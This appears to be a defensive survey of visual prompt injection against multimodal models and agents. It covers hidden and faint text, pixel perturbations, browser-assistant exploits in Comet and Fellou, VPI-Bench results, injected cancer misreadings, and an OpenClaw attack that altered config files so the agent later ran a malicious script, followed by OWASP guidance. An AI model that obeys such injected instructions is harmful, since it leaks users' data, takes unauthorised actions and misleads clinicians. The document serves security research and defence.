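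The researchers first tried existing methods on three commercial models, and none succeeded more than 18% of the time. The best method was a plain written instruction in the style of VPI-Bench, an earlier benchmark, but it extracted no private facts from any of the three models. Chen and colleagues suggest that models can read such text but may treat it as part of the document.

They then built a stronger attack, in which the text in the image supplies the beginning of the output the attacker wants instead of describing a task that competes with the user's question. If that fails, a second model rewrites the text, guided by a third model's score of how close the reply came. The search uses up to 1,600 queries per task.

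| Model | Plain written instruction: tool calls | New attack: tool calls | New attack: private facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 47% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 47% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 85% | 99% |

On three open-weight models the new attack succeeded at least 82% of the time in both scenarios.

The attack succeeded on the two more resistant models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, mostly because of the repeated rewriting. Without it, the attack produced the tool call the attacker wanted in no more than 6% of tasks on either model. Successful attacks on Claude took a median of 17 rounds of rewriting, compared with one for Gemini. A security team that tries a few hostile images and sees them all fail has therefore learned little about how the model would fare against a persistent attacker.

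The attacker in these tests knew the user's question, but a restaurant putting such text on a receipt would not. Chen and colleagues tested how much this mattered by moving text that had worked to a different document with a different question. The text still produced the attacker's tool call in 30% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, about two-thirds of the original rates.

### Text that is hard to notice

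A user may notice readable instructions in an image. Attackers can make the text smaller or fainter, but the model may then miss it too. Nagaraja and colleagues made 800 attempts at each of five text sizes, and the success rate fell from 38% at the largest size to zero at the smallest.

They also tried colouring the text to match the photo behind it. The method that blended the letters most closely into the picture succeeded at most 10% of the time. The most successful method, which left the lettering more uniform, reached 64%. Wording also mattered, since a simpler instruction in the same colour and position succeeded only 41% of the time. The team estimated visibility from differences in pixel values, which can't establish whether a person would notice the words.

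Newer models differ widely in how they respond to faint or very small text. Chen and colleagues reduced the contrast of their injected line until it nearly matched the page. The attack's success rate on tool calls fell from 47% to zero for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but only from 85% to 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Very small lettering had a similar effect, with success rates of 5% for GPT-5.5, 7% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 76% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a receipt assistant built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a line that an employee would overlook may be almost as dangerous as one that is easy to read.

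In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) added faint text and an adversarial perturbation to images. They had no access to the internals of their target models, so they prepared the images on open vision encoders. They then asked four commercial models to describe an image or answer a question about it, using 100 images for each task. Another model scored how closely each reply matched the attacker's sentence, from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success. The attack succeeded between 53% and 82% of the time on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, but 2% to 8% of the time on Claude 4.5.

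The low threshold makes the description results look stronger than they are. On GPT-4o the attack counted as successful for 74% of images, yet the average similarity to the attacker's sentence was only 0.34, so many replies must have resembled it only loosely. The question-answering results are more convincing because the average similarity on the same model was 0.82. But the attacker's sentence in that test was a stock wrong answer from multiple-choice tests, which a model might produce more readily than an unusual command.

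The perturbation contributed more to the attack's success than the faint text did. When Ding and colleagues left out the text, the success rate on GPT-4o fell from 74% to 54%. They found that the text alone had little effect unless someone asked the model whether the image contained text.

### Perturbations with no readable text

A perturbation can also work without any lettering. The attacker looks for a set of small pixel changes, δ, such that

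M(xₚ, xᵥ + δ) = yₜ, with every value in δ between −ε and ε

Here M is the model, xₚ and xᵥ are the text prompt and the image as before, yₜ is the output the attacker wants, and the limit ε keeps each change small. With full access to M, a program can calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel value to make yₜ more likely, make a small change, and repeat.

Yang and colleagues used this approach to make a model answer a different question from the one in the text. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. To find where it combines the picture with the question, they trained small classifiers to identify the animal in a photo from the values at each layer. Rewording the question had little effect on the classifiers' accuracy, but asking about a plant instead of an animal lowered it by about 25% in the middle layers of one model. The researchers therefore designed their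 perturbations to act on those layers.

Yang and colleagues tested 500 images from each of three datasets on six open models, preparing each image on a source model different from the one they attacked. An attempt succeeded if the attacked model carried out the attacker's task, and on average 66.36% of attempts succeeded. The rate was as high as 96% on BLIP-2, an older model, but only 13% to 29% on Qwen2.5-VL, the most recent of the six. The average uses whichever source model worked best against each target, which a real attacker might not know in advance. They did not test the attack on commercial models.

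Perturbations do work on commercial models when the attacker only wants to change what the model reports seeing. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used five open models to alter photos so that image encoders would process them like a different, chosen photo. In August 2026 they asked Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and three versions of GPT-5.6 to each describe 1,000 images briefly. An attempt succeeded if a judging model rated the similarity between the descriptions of the altered photo and the chosen photo at 0.5 or higher. Success rates ranged from 55.7% on one version of GPT-5.6 to 81.2% on Gemini, with an average of 66.7%.

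*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports that the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, developed perturbations that can be reused on arbitrary images, so an attacker may not need a new one for every picture. The paper reports success rates 23.7% higher on GPT-4o and 19.9% higher on Gemini 2.0 than those of the best earlier reusable method.

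Making a model misidentify an image as a dog is much easier than making it send an email. Ding and colleagues point out that an attacker who imitates another photograph can convey what that photograph shows, but many instructions can't be shown in a photograph. Chen and colleagues suggest that the number of possible outputs may also explain the difference. A classifier with 1,000 categories has only 1,000 possible outputs, while a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible outputs the length of a 20-token tool call. Their results are consistent with this explanation. Two attacks that used only perturbations, one of them prepared on three recent open models, never succeeded in either scenario on any of the six models they tested.

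### Whether perturbations transfer between models

An attacker who can't get a commercial model's weights needs image perturbations that transfer from other models. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested transfer on more than 40 open models. They optimised images to make a model give answers that were both harmful and useful to a wide range of requests. The images always worked on the models used to make them but had little or no effect on other models, even when the researchers optimised an image on eight models at once or tested it on a model with the same vision encoder.

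The images transferred only between very similar models. When two models started from the same components and had overlapping training data, images prepared on the first raised the second's score for harmful and useful answers, as rated by a judging model, from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The first model's score was about 87.5%. Images prepared on eight very similar models worked almost as well on a ninth. Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't claim transfer is impossible.

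Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proposed an explanation. They start with a network that turns its input x into an internal list of H numbers, φ(x), and combines those numbers using weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

If one network outputs w · φ(x), a second network can compute the same function with internal numbers Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Any change to the input therefore affects both outputs equally. But adding the same change δ to each network's internal numbers shifts the first output by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ), and these generally differ.

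If Q is a random rotation, the second shift is as likely to go the wrong way as the right way. For the most efficient attack on the first network, the average size of the effect on the second is roughly √(2/(πH)) times the original, where H is the number of internal numbers. When H is 4,096, that is about 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on a typical vision-language model much like a direct change to the language model's internal values. The encoder and projection insert vectors among those values, whereas text arrives as tokens that different models process in broadly similar ways. In their tests, text jailbreaks prepared on two models were tried on 14 others, succeeding up to 100% of the time on some and never on others. Image jailbreaks transferred only when the models' internal representations of images were closely aligned.

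The analogy is imperfect because the attacker does change the input by changing pixels, but it may still explain why some perturbations transfer between models and others don't. Encoders trained on similar photographs probably represent dogs in similar ways, which would help Jia and colleagues' images work on many models. A jailbreak or an exact tool call also depends on how the language model uses the encoder's output, and that varies more from model to model.

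*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) challenges the 2024 result more directly. It describes image jailbreaks that do transfer across models, and attributes earlier failures to patterns fitted too closely to a single model. Its method targets the meaning of a reply instead of a fixed string. This is evidence that poor transfer was partly due to the older methods, though targeting meaning is less useful to an attacker who needs an exact tool call.

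Written instructions seem to transfer better between models. Chen and colleagues refined text against Claude Opus 4.7, then tried it unchanged on two other models. It produced the exact tool call in 20% of tasks on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### When text and image work together

The strongest mixed-input result comes from Chen and colleagues' simulation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, connected to the chat service Discord. The attacker, an untrusted member of a channel, sends the agent a message and an image, as the supplier does in the receipt example. The application surrounds such messages with warnings not to follow instructions in them. In each of 100 tasks, the attacker tried to make the agent overwrite one of its configuration files with text the attacker had chosen, without producing any other output that might alert someone.

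Even after 1,600 steps of refinement, text-only attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32% of tasks against Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the attacker sent a fixed message with a refined image, the success rate rose to 90% against GPT-5.5 and 100% against Gemini. The message made the outsider's content harder to distinguish from the owner's requests, and the image specified the action to take. One such pair also worked on a real OpenClaw agent.

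The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the image. The text-only attack used a different style of instruction from the one in the image, and the researchers report no image-only result for this agent, so the new style could account for part of the attack's higher success rate. The result matters to defenders either way, because a model that resisted every text attack in the test failed in nine cases out of ten once the attacker could add an image.

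An image can also supply the harmful part of a request whose text is harmless. *Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Texts* describes a study in which researchers moved the harmful phrase from a request into a picture and left an innocuous question as the text. They tested 12 models on 13 kinds of unsafe request, and the attack worked on a range of the models. This was a jailbreak because the user supplied both the text and the image, but an outsider could split an instruction in the same way.

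### Why the reported rates differ so much

Researchers disagree about how serious these attacks are because the same method can perform very differently in different tests. Ding and colleagues' method succeeded more than half the time on three of four commercial models in their own tests. But when Chen and colleagues ran it, it extracted private facts in at most 1% of tasks and produced the right tool call in at most 10%.

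Both results can be correct. Chen and colleagues used newer models, scanned documents and specific questions, and they required an exact output. They also note that the method works only on low-resolution images. The studies in this field differ on nearly all of these conditions:

| Study | Attacker's access to the target | User's request | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
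| Nagaraja and colleagues, hidden text | Interface | None | The attacker's words replace the description | Up to 64% |
| Ding and colleagues | None; images prepared on open encoders | A description or an answer | Similarity above 0.3 | 53–82% on three models, 2–8% on Claude 4.5 |
| Yang and colleagues | None; images prepared on other open models | An answer | The model carries out the attacker's task | 66.36% on average |
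| Jia and colleagues | None; images prepared on open models | A short description | Similarity of at least 0.5 | 66.7% on average |
| Chen and colleagues, tool calls | Interface, up to 1,600 queries | An answer about a document | The exact tool call | 47–85% on commercial models |

The same attack on the same model can produce very different results. Jia and colleagues ran an older method, AdvDiffVLM, on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and recorded a success rate of 27.7%. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports a rate of zero for the same method and model, but uses a similarity threshold of 0.9 instead of 0.5. The stricter threshold can't fully explain the difference, because the average similarity, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was 0.297 in the first test and 0.043 in the second. The two teams must have run the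 method or scored the replies differently.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. Jia and colleagues' attack had an average success rate of 85.5% on six commercial models in tests with 100 image pairs, but 75.0% on the same models with 1,000. Ding and colleagues' success rate on GPT-4o fell from 74% to 64.7% with the same increase in sample size. A result such as 47 successes in 100 tasks has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way from chance alone. Commercial services also change over time, and *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) cautions that repeating a test with the same model name and prompt may not give the same results.

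The ranking of models also changes with the test. Claude 4.5 resisted nearly all of Ding and colleagues' images, but Jia and colleagues' images fooled Claude Opus 5 in 75.6% of cases, more often than any version of GPT-5.6. A good result on one kind of test therefore doesn't show that a model is generally safer with images.

Chen and colleagues' test is the closest match to an application like the receipt assistant, because it includes a real request, a document and an action with consequences. Its 47% is the share of tasks in which a long search found an image that worked, not the chance that a given hostile receipt will work. The researchers placed each image in the user's message. They expect the attack to be weaker when the image arrives as the result of a tool call, since developers train models to give such results less authority, but they did not test this.

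### Image owners who use the same effect

People can use visual prompt injection to protect photos they share online. *Leave My Images Alone* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents ImageProtector, a tool that adds a faint perturbation to a photo before its owner posts it. If someone later asks a model where the photo was taken or who is in it, the perturbation makes the model refuse to answer.

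The researchers tested six open-weight models with 100 image-question pairs from each of four datasets, asking each question three times. Another model judged whether each reply was a refusal. On average, the models refused 95% of the time when the owner had anticipated the exact question and 86% when the owner had prepared only for general ones. Refusals became less common in longer conversations, falling from 88% to about 70% in one test with general questions.

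The owner needs full access to the models, and Shao and colleagues have not shown that the method works on closed commercial ones. A snooper can also remove the protection. In a test on one model, adding random noise to the images cut refusals from over 90% to almost zero, but also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 92% to about 80%. Shao and colleagues consider that loss a serious drawback for the snooper, but someone searching thousands of photos for home addresses might well accept it.

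## How a misled model causes harm in agents and other applications

The success rates so far measure how often attacks produced outputs such as a wrong description or a correctly formatted tool call. Whether those outputs cause harm depends on the application around the model. Harm requires three conditions: the model reads images that an outsider could have made or altered, its output can expose private data or lead to an action, and nothing checks the output before it takes effect.

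A receipt assistant that files claims by itself meets all three conditions. If a manager compares every claim with its receipt, a hostile line can still inflate the amount, but the company loses money only when the manager misses the difference. A spending limit would reduce the loss without making the model any harder to mislead.

To steal data, an attacker also needs a way to send it out. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) links to an earlier post in which he named the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta". The private facts that Chen and colleagues extracted, for example, appeared only in the model's reply. In an ordinary chat, that reply goes to the user, who probably knows them already. The attacker learns them only if the reply appears somewhere public, or if the model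 can send an email or open a web address. In the calendar demonstration, the Zapier connection provided a way to send the data out.

### When the wrong answer is the harm

In medicine, a model can cause harm without any tools, because a doctor may act on its answer. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) tested four models on images of confirmed cancers from 18 patients, including liver scans, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy pictures and microscope slides. The researchers asked the models to describe each image, with and without an injected instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. They put the instruction in the text prompt, in the image itself, or in another image sent just before it.

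| Model | Cancers missed without injection | Cancers missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The injection figures combine text and image attacks. An instruction in the preceding image was less effective overall than one in the prompt or the scan. On GPT-4o and Reka Core, faint or tiny lettering worked about as well as large, clear lettering. Low contrast weakened the attack on the Claude models, cutting Claude 3.5's miss rate from 58% to 33%.

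An attacker would have to alter the image before it reached the model, which Clusmann and colleagues suggest could happen at an outside imaging provider, on an unprotected disc, or through a malicious browser extension on a hospital computer. Faint lettering leaves the rest of the scan intact, so a radiologist can still see the tumour. The danger is greatest where the model's description is used instead of a radiologist's reading, and the researchers recommend that experts double-check critical decisions. Telling the model to behave ethically cut successful injections on Claude 3.5 from 64.8% to 27.8%, but neither this instruction nor a second, supervising model protected the other three models.

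The study used only 18 images and one general request. Its models were also poor diagnostic tools without an attack, missing between a sixth and two-fifths of the cancers.

Some of the same researchers have since tested somewhat newer models. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, used 100 short clips of surgery and endoscopy. The models had tasks such as spotting bleeding, polyps or a forgotten needle. The researchers overlaid misleading text on a few frames, part of the clip or all of it.

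| Model | Accuracy without injection | Accuracy with text throughout the clip |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 16% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 24% |

Text at the start of a clip lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy only to 71%, but Qwen's to 39%. In a closer study of ten clips with bleeding and ten without, false text made models both miss real bleeding and report bleeding that wasn't there. Text disguised as device information, which a surgeon might well ignore, was as effective on o4-mini-high as the obvious version, but had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

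In the bleeding tests, the overlay made a false statement about the video, so the result resembles an ordinary misreading, except that it was caused on purpose. Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before giving a verdict, and found errors in those steps too. They conclude that the text disrupts perception and doesn't just override the final answer. That may be right, but a model can also produce intermediate steps that fit a conclusion it has already taken from the overlay.

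The newest model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was over a year old when the paper appeared in July 2026. Neither medical study tested a model released in 2026, so their error rates are not reliable estimates for current products. In tests on documents, Chen and colleagues found that some 2026 models still follow instructions in images, but their rates for tool calls can't be used to estimate how often a model would miss a tumour.

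### How browser assistants expose private data

A browser assistant meets the first two conditions almost by design, because it reads pages that strangers wrote and can use the accounts the user is logged in to. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes flaws in two such products. Their employer, the browser company Brave, made the flaws public on 21 October 2025.

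The first was in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, which let users take a screenshot of a web page and ask questions about it. Chaikin hid instructions on a page in a colour that barely stood out from the background. When the user took a screenshot, Comet recognised the text and passed it to the model without separating it from the user's question. The model could then use the browser's tools to carry out the hidden instructions. Filters that inspect a page's text offered no protection because the instructions came from an image. The attack worked only if the user took a screenshot of that page.

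The second flaw, in a browser called Fellou, involved visible text and required even less action from the user. Fellou was somewhat resistant to hidden instructions, but it sent a page's content to its model as soon as the user asked it to open the page, even if the user never requested a summary.

Brave reported the Comet flaw on 1 October, 20 days before publication, and the Fellou flaw on 20 August. Its post lists no fix from either company. The post also gives no success rates, and Brave competes with both products and plans its own agent features. The post is therefore better evidence that the attacks were possible than of how often they would work. Brave also found a prompt injection in a third browser, Opera Neon, and delayed publishing the details at Opera's request.

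These attacks get around the same-origin policy, one of the web's oldest protections. The policy stops a script on one website from reading data on another, so a page with a hostile advertisement can't get into the visitor's bank account. But a browser assistant moves between sites with the user's logins. Chaikin and Sahib point out that a comment on Reddit could therefore lead an assistant to act in a bank, an email service or a company's internal systems. The browser doesn't detect anything unusual because the assistant has permission to visit each site.

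In an audit of Comet, Trail of Bits identified four further techniques that could make the assistant collect private Gmail data and send it out. They use fake security checks, system instructions and user requests. The techniques rely on disguising the purpose or source of text, and any of them could presumably be used in an image as well. In June, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that the company LayerX had got several AI browsers, including Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, to bypass their guardrails. Both results are further evidence that browser assistants can leak data, but they aren't evidence about images in particular.

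### Agents that act on what is on the screen

A computer-use agent controls a whole computer. It takes screenshots, moves the mouse, types, opens files and runs commands. A browser agent works only inside a browser. It often reads a page's HTML, the source text behind what appears on screen, as well as looking at the page.

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured whether hostile text on the screen could make such agents do real damage. The researchers built working imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email client. In each of 306 cases, a user gave the agent a harmless job, such as finding the cheapest pair of glasses, and did not supervise it. The attacker's instruction appeared in a pop-up on the shopping, travel and news sites, and in a message or an email on the other two services. The attacker might want the agent to delete a file, run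 a command, or find a document containing bank details and send it away. More than half the cases combined an unauthorised action with a leak of private data.

The researchers recorded two rates. The attempted rate counts cases in which the agent started on the attacker's task, and the success rate counts those in which it finished. Three language models judged each run by majority vote, and their verdicts on completed tasks agreed with human labels 95% of the time. These are some of the success rates:

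| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer use | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer use | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser | 100% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, browser | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |

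The browser agents could read the hostile text in the HTML as well as in the image, so their figures don't isolate the effect of image attacks. The computer-use agent relied on screenshots, so its lower figures are a better guide to what an attacker can do with an image.

Cao and colleagues attribute the gap between the two kinds of agent partly to protections that Anthropic builds into its computer-use software. The comparison doesn't settle this, because the agents worked on different sets of tasks and received the hostile text in different forms. The pattern also reversed on Messenger, where Sonnet 3.7 did worse in the protected software. Messenger made up only about 23 of the 306 cases, though, so that reversal might be chance.

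The email and messaging results matter more for most companies than the near-perfect scores on the shopping site, because anyone can send an email, but a shop doesn't normally let a seller open a pop-up over a product page. The computer-use agents were also least likely to recognise an attack in email, doing so in under 16% of cases.

The user's own request made a large difference to how often an agent followed injected instructions. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task 96.67% of the time when the user asked it to reply to emails, and 16.67% of the time when the user asked it to summarise them. Cao and colleagues argue that replying already involves writing and sending, so an instruction to send something fits the task. By the same logic, a receipt assistant would be more likely to follow an instruction about the amount of a claim than one about deleting files.

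Most of these pop-ups and messages were in plain view, and a person watching the screen would probably have stopped the agent. In the benchmark, nobody is watching, as is the case when people delegate a task to an agent to save time. Both Claude models were vulnerable whether the hostile message appeared in the first screenshot or a later one.

The models in VPI-Bench date from 2024 and 2025, and plain instructions like those it uses have become less effective. In Chen and colleagues' tests on commercial models from 2026, similar instructions seldom produced a tool call, though an attacker who kept rewriting the text was much more successful. Zhao and colleagues' web agents reported hidden text far more often than they acted on it. A benchmark will therefore overstate the risk of an action if it counts only whether a model repeats the injected text, and understate it if it tries each attack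 only once.

*FrontierBreach*, a newer benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and checks for consequences such as stolen data and ransomware. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on models from every leading developer, including Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark's stated aims don't include images, so its results are more informative about agents in general than about image-based attacks.

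A robot that steers by camera can meet the same three conditions. Anyone who can put up a sign along its route can supply an untrusted image, and the unwanted action is then physical. A person also has less time to intervene than when an agent is filling in a form.

### Instructions that outlast the conversation

An unwanted action normally ends with its session, but the damage can last longer if the agent saves notes and rereads them later. Many agents keep notes about the user, their tools and their standing instructions, and load these notes into the system prompt at the start of each session.

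Chen and colleagues' attack on OpenClaw put new text into configuration files that the agent loads at every launch. The text gave the agent permission to do something it would otherwise refuse, such as running commands from a particular website. The attacker then sent a second message asking a real OpenClaw agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro to do this, and the agent downloaded and ran a malicious script.

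The image entered the system as untrusted content from a stranger, wrapped in warnings, but it added a sentence to a file that the model later read as part of its own instructions. After that, the attacker needed only an ordinary text message. The altered file stays in effect until someone notices it, and the attacker can delete the original messages from the channel.

An attack on a receipt assistant with a memory would be harder to notice. If a malicious receipt could make the assistant record that claims from one restaurant need no review, the attacker might benefit from every later visit by any employee, even when the receipt is clean. An investigator who examined only a suspicious later claim would find nothing wrong with its image.

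### What developers publish about their own agents

Developers publish safety test results for new models in documents called system cards. For agents, the most detailed figures come from Anthropic. VentureBeat compared the documents that four companies had published by spring 2026. Anthropic reported injection results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 with known attacks on connectors, which link a model to other services, and reported a single score. Google published no injection figures for its Gemini 3 models. Meta used AgentDojo, a set of 97 agent tasks. According to Cao and colleagues, the injected text in AgentDojo doesn't reach agents that work from screenshots alone.

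Anthropic's results vary with the task, the number of attempts and the protections in place:

| Model | Setting | What the rate counts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Browser extension | Share of all attacks, with up to 100 attempts per scenario | 8.0% without added safeguards, 1.4% with the improved ones |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | A single attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
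| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | Success by the 200th attempt | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Opus 5 | Browser | 129 test scenarios | 0% |
| Opus 5 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |

The first row is from Anthropic, the figures for Opus 4.6 are from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 5 are from The Decoder.

Opus 4.6 shows how much a single-attempt rate can leave out. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

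1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If attempts were independent, a per-attempt success rate *p* of 17.8% would give an attacker a more than 99.9% chance of at least one success in 36 attempts. The measured rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6%, so the attempts aren't independent. Attacks seem to fail almost every time in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others. An attacker who can send many images, or one image to many people, will eventually find the vulnerable scenarios. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, so a good result in one setting is little evidence of safety in another.

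The Opus 5 figures are a marked improvement on those of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, which had a rate of 5.5% on the Gray Swan test. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting injection in coding, computer use and browsing. In October 2025, Willison was still sceptical of browser agents in general and expected the following months to show how well their protections worked. The published results for Anthropic's browser agent are much better than a sceptic would have predicted.

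If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero successes would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The Decoder also reports that the near-immunity applies to Anthropic's own software. A company that builds a receipt assistant on the same model through the API may not have the same safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model to date on an outside test of indirect injection. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test in the card, but it also notes that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

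The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 divides its injection results into coding, computer use and browser use, with no separate category for images. The computer-use results must include some visual attacks, since such agents work from screenshots. But a screenshot of a hostile email and a photograph with faint lettering are different problems, and a combined rate can't show how a model handles either. The browser results are even harder to interpret, because an agent may have read the hostile text in the HTML rather than in an image. A developer choosing a model to read receipts would need a test that uses receipts, preferably one that allows as many attempts as Chen and colleagues did.

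### Demonstrations and real attacks

The cases above come from researchers, and none involves an unwitting victim. Brave's staff wrote the hostile page that misled Comet, and both medical studies were simulations. Chen and colleagues attacked a real agent to show that their method worked. There is good evidence that image attacks are possible in real products, but very little that criminals use them. OWASP ranks prompt injection first on its list of risks even though it has counted few incidents of any kind.

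One likely reason is that text injections are easier to write and revise than image injections. Chen and colleagues cite work in which adaptive text attacks succeeded against every combination of model and defence tested. Attackers have little reason to work on an image while a sentence in an email is enough. That could change as developers get better at filtering text. In the OpenClaw simulation, adding an image was already decisive against GPT-5.5.

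A real attack might also go unrecorded. If scaling or transparency hid the text, the stored upload may look harmless to an investigator. A company that keeps the original receipt and the finished claim, but not the image as the model received it, would probably assume that an inflated total came from the model misreading the receipt.

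## What application-security frameworks say about image and mixed inputs

The developer of the receipt assistant can use several kinds of published guidance. OWASP maintains three documents. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the main risks of software built on large language models (LLMs), its AI Exchange gives advice on controls, and its AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) lists security requirements, each written so that an auditor can test it. MITRE, an American non-profit, and NIST, the US standards agency, publish catalogues that give attacks and weaknesses shared names.

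### Hidden instructions in the 2025 Top 10

OWASP's 2025 entry on prompt injection defines the attack broadly enough to include images. Under its definition, an injection doesn't have to be visible or readable to a person "as long as the content is parsed by the model". That description fits faint lettering, adversarial perturbations and text that appears only after downscaling. It also implies that the version of an image that matters is the one the model receives, though the entry doesn't state this.

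A short paragraph on multimodal AI follows. Its one example is an instruction hidden in an image that accompanies harmless text. OWASP warns that cross-modal attacks may be hard to detect and mitigate with current techniques, and calls for research into defences made for multimodal systems. The entry then recommends seven measures, none of them specific to images. The receipt examples and tests below show how each might apply:

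| OWASP's 2025 measure | Applied to receipts | What an auditor could test |
|---|---|---|
| Constrain the model through its system prompt | Tell it to extract three fields and ignore attempts to change the task | That the instruction exists |
| Define output formats and check them with ordinary code | Require a merchant, a date and a total | That the code rejects malformed output |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Search a transcript of the receipt for suspicious text | That the filter catches a set of known samples |
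| Give the application the least access it needs | Let it draft claims but not approve or pay them | That an attempt to pay a claim fails |
| Require human approval for high-risk actions | Send large claims to a manager | That a large claim waits for approval |
| Separate and label external content | Mark the image as untrusted | That the label is there |
| Test with simulated attacks | Include hostile receipts | That the tests took place and used images |

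The format check, the access limit and the approval step have the clearest tests. They take effect after the model has produced its output, so they work the same way whether the injected instruction arrived in a picture or an email. An auditor can confirm that the wording of the system prompt and the label is present, but has to attack the model repeatedly to find out whether it follows them.

Some of OWASP's advice assumes text input. It suggests checking strings for prohibited content, but an image has no strings until OCR software extracts them. OWASP also suggests checking each response for groundedness, which is whether the source material supports it. If an attacker adds a line with a false total to a receipt, a response that repeats that total is still grounded in the receipt. The format check has a similar weakness, because 310 and 31 are both valid numbers.

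OWASP writes that these measures can reduce the impact of prompt injection, but that it is unclear whether any foolproof prevention exists. For images, the 2025 entry gives developers a clear warning and some sound general advice, but no requirement that an auditor could mark as passed or failed.

### What the 2026 edition adds

OWASP (2026) dates the new edition 3 August on its resources page. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a post in a Taiwanese series on AI security, found that on 12 August OWASP's main Top 10 page still showed the 2025 list, with a statement that there was no newer version. OWASP (2026) announced the edition in a press release on 2 September. A team that reviewed its design in August could easily have worked from the older entry.

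Prompt injection still ranks first. The 2025 entry stated that models "may" be susceptible to cross-modal attacks. The entry now covers those attacks, as well as injections that persist in a model's memory and the greater damage that agents can do. Invicti calls cross-modal injection "an increasingly viable and mostly undefended vector". Chen and colleagues' attack on OpenClaw combined all three additions. An image changed a file that the agent reread at every launch, and the agent later ran a malicious script.

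Five other entries also matter to an application that accepts images. The third column matches them with cases from earlier sections or from OWASP's own scenarios:

| 2026 entry and rank | What it covers | A case with images |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive Agency, 3 | Damaging actions that follow unexpected or manipulated output | The calendar demonstration, in which the software approved tool calls automatically |
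| Unbounded Consumption, 6 | Requests that cost the attacker little and the operator a lot | Very large images that produce many tokens |
| Misinformation, 7 | Wrong output that influences a decision or action | A model that reports a healthy organ when the scan shows cancer |
| Hidden Context Exposure, 8 | Leaks of system prompts, tool descriptions and other hidden material | Private facts that Chen and colleagues extracted from system prompts |
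| Improper Output Handling, 10 | Unsafe use of model output, including software that fetches links automatically | An image link in a reply that carries private data out |

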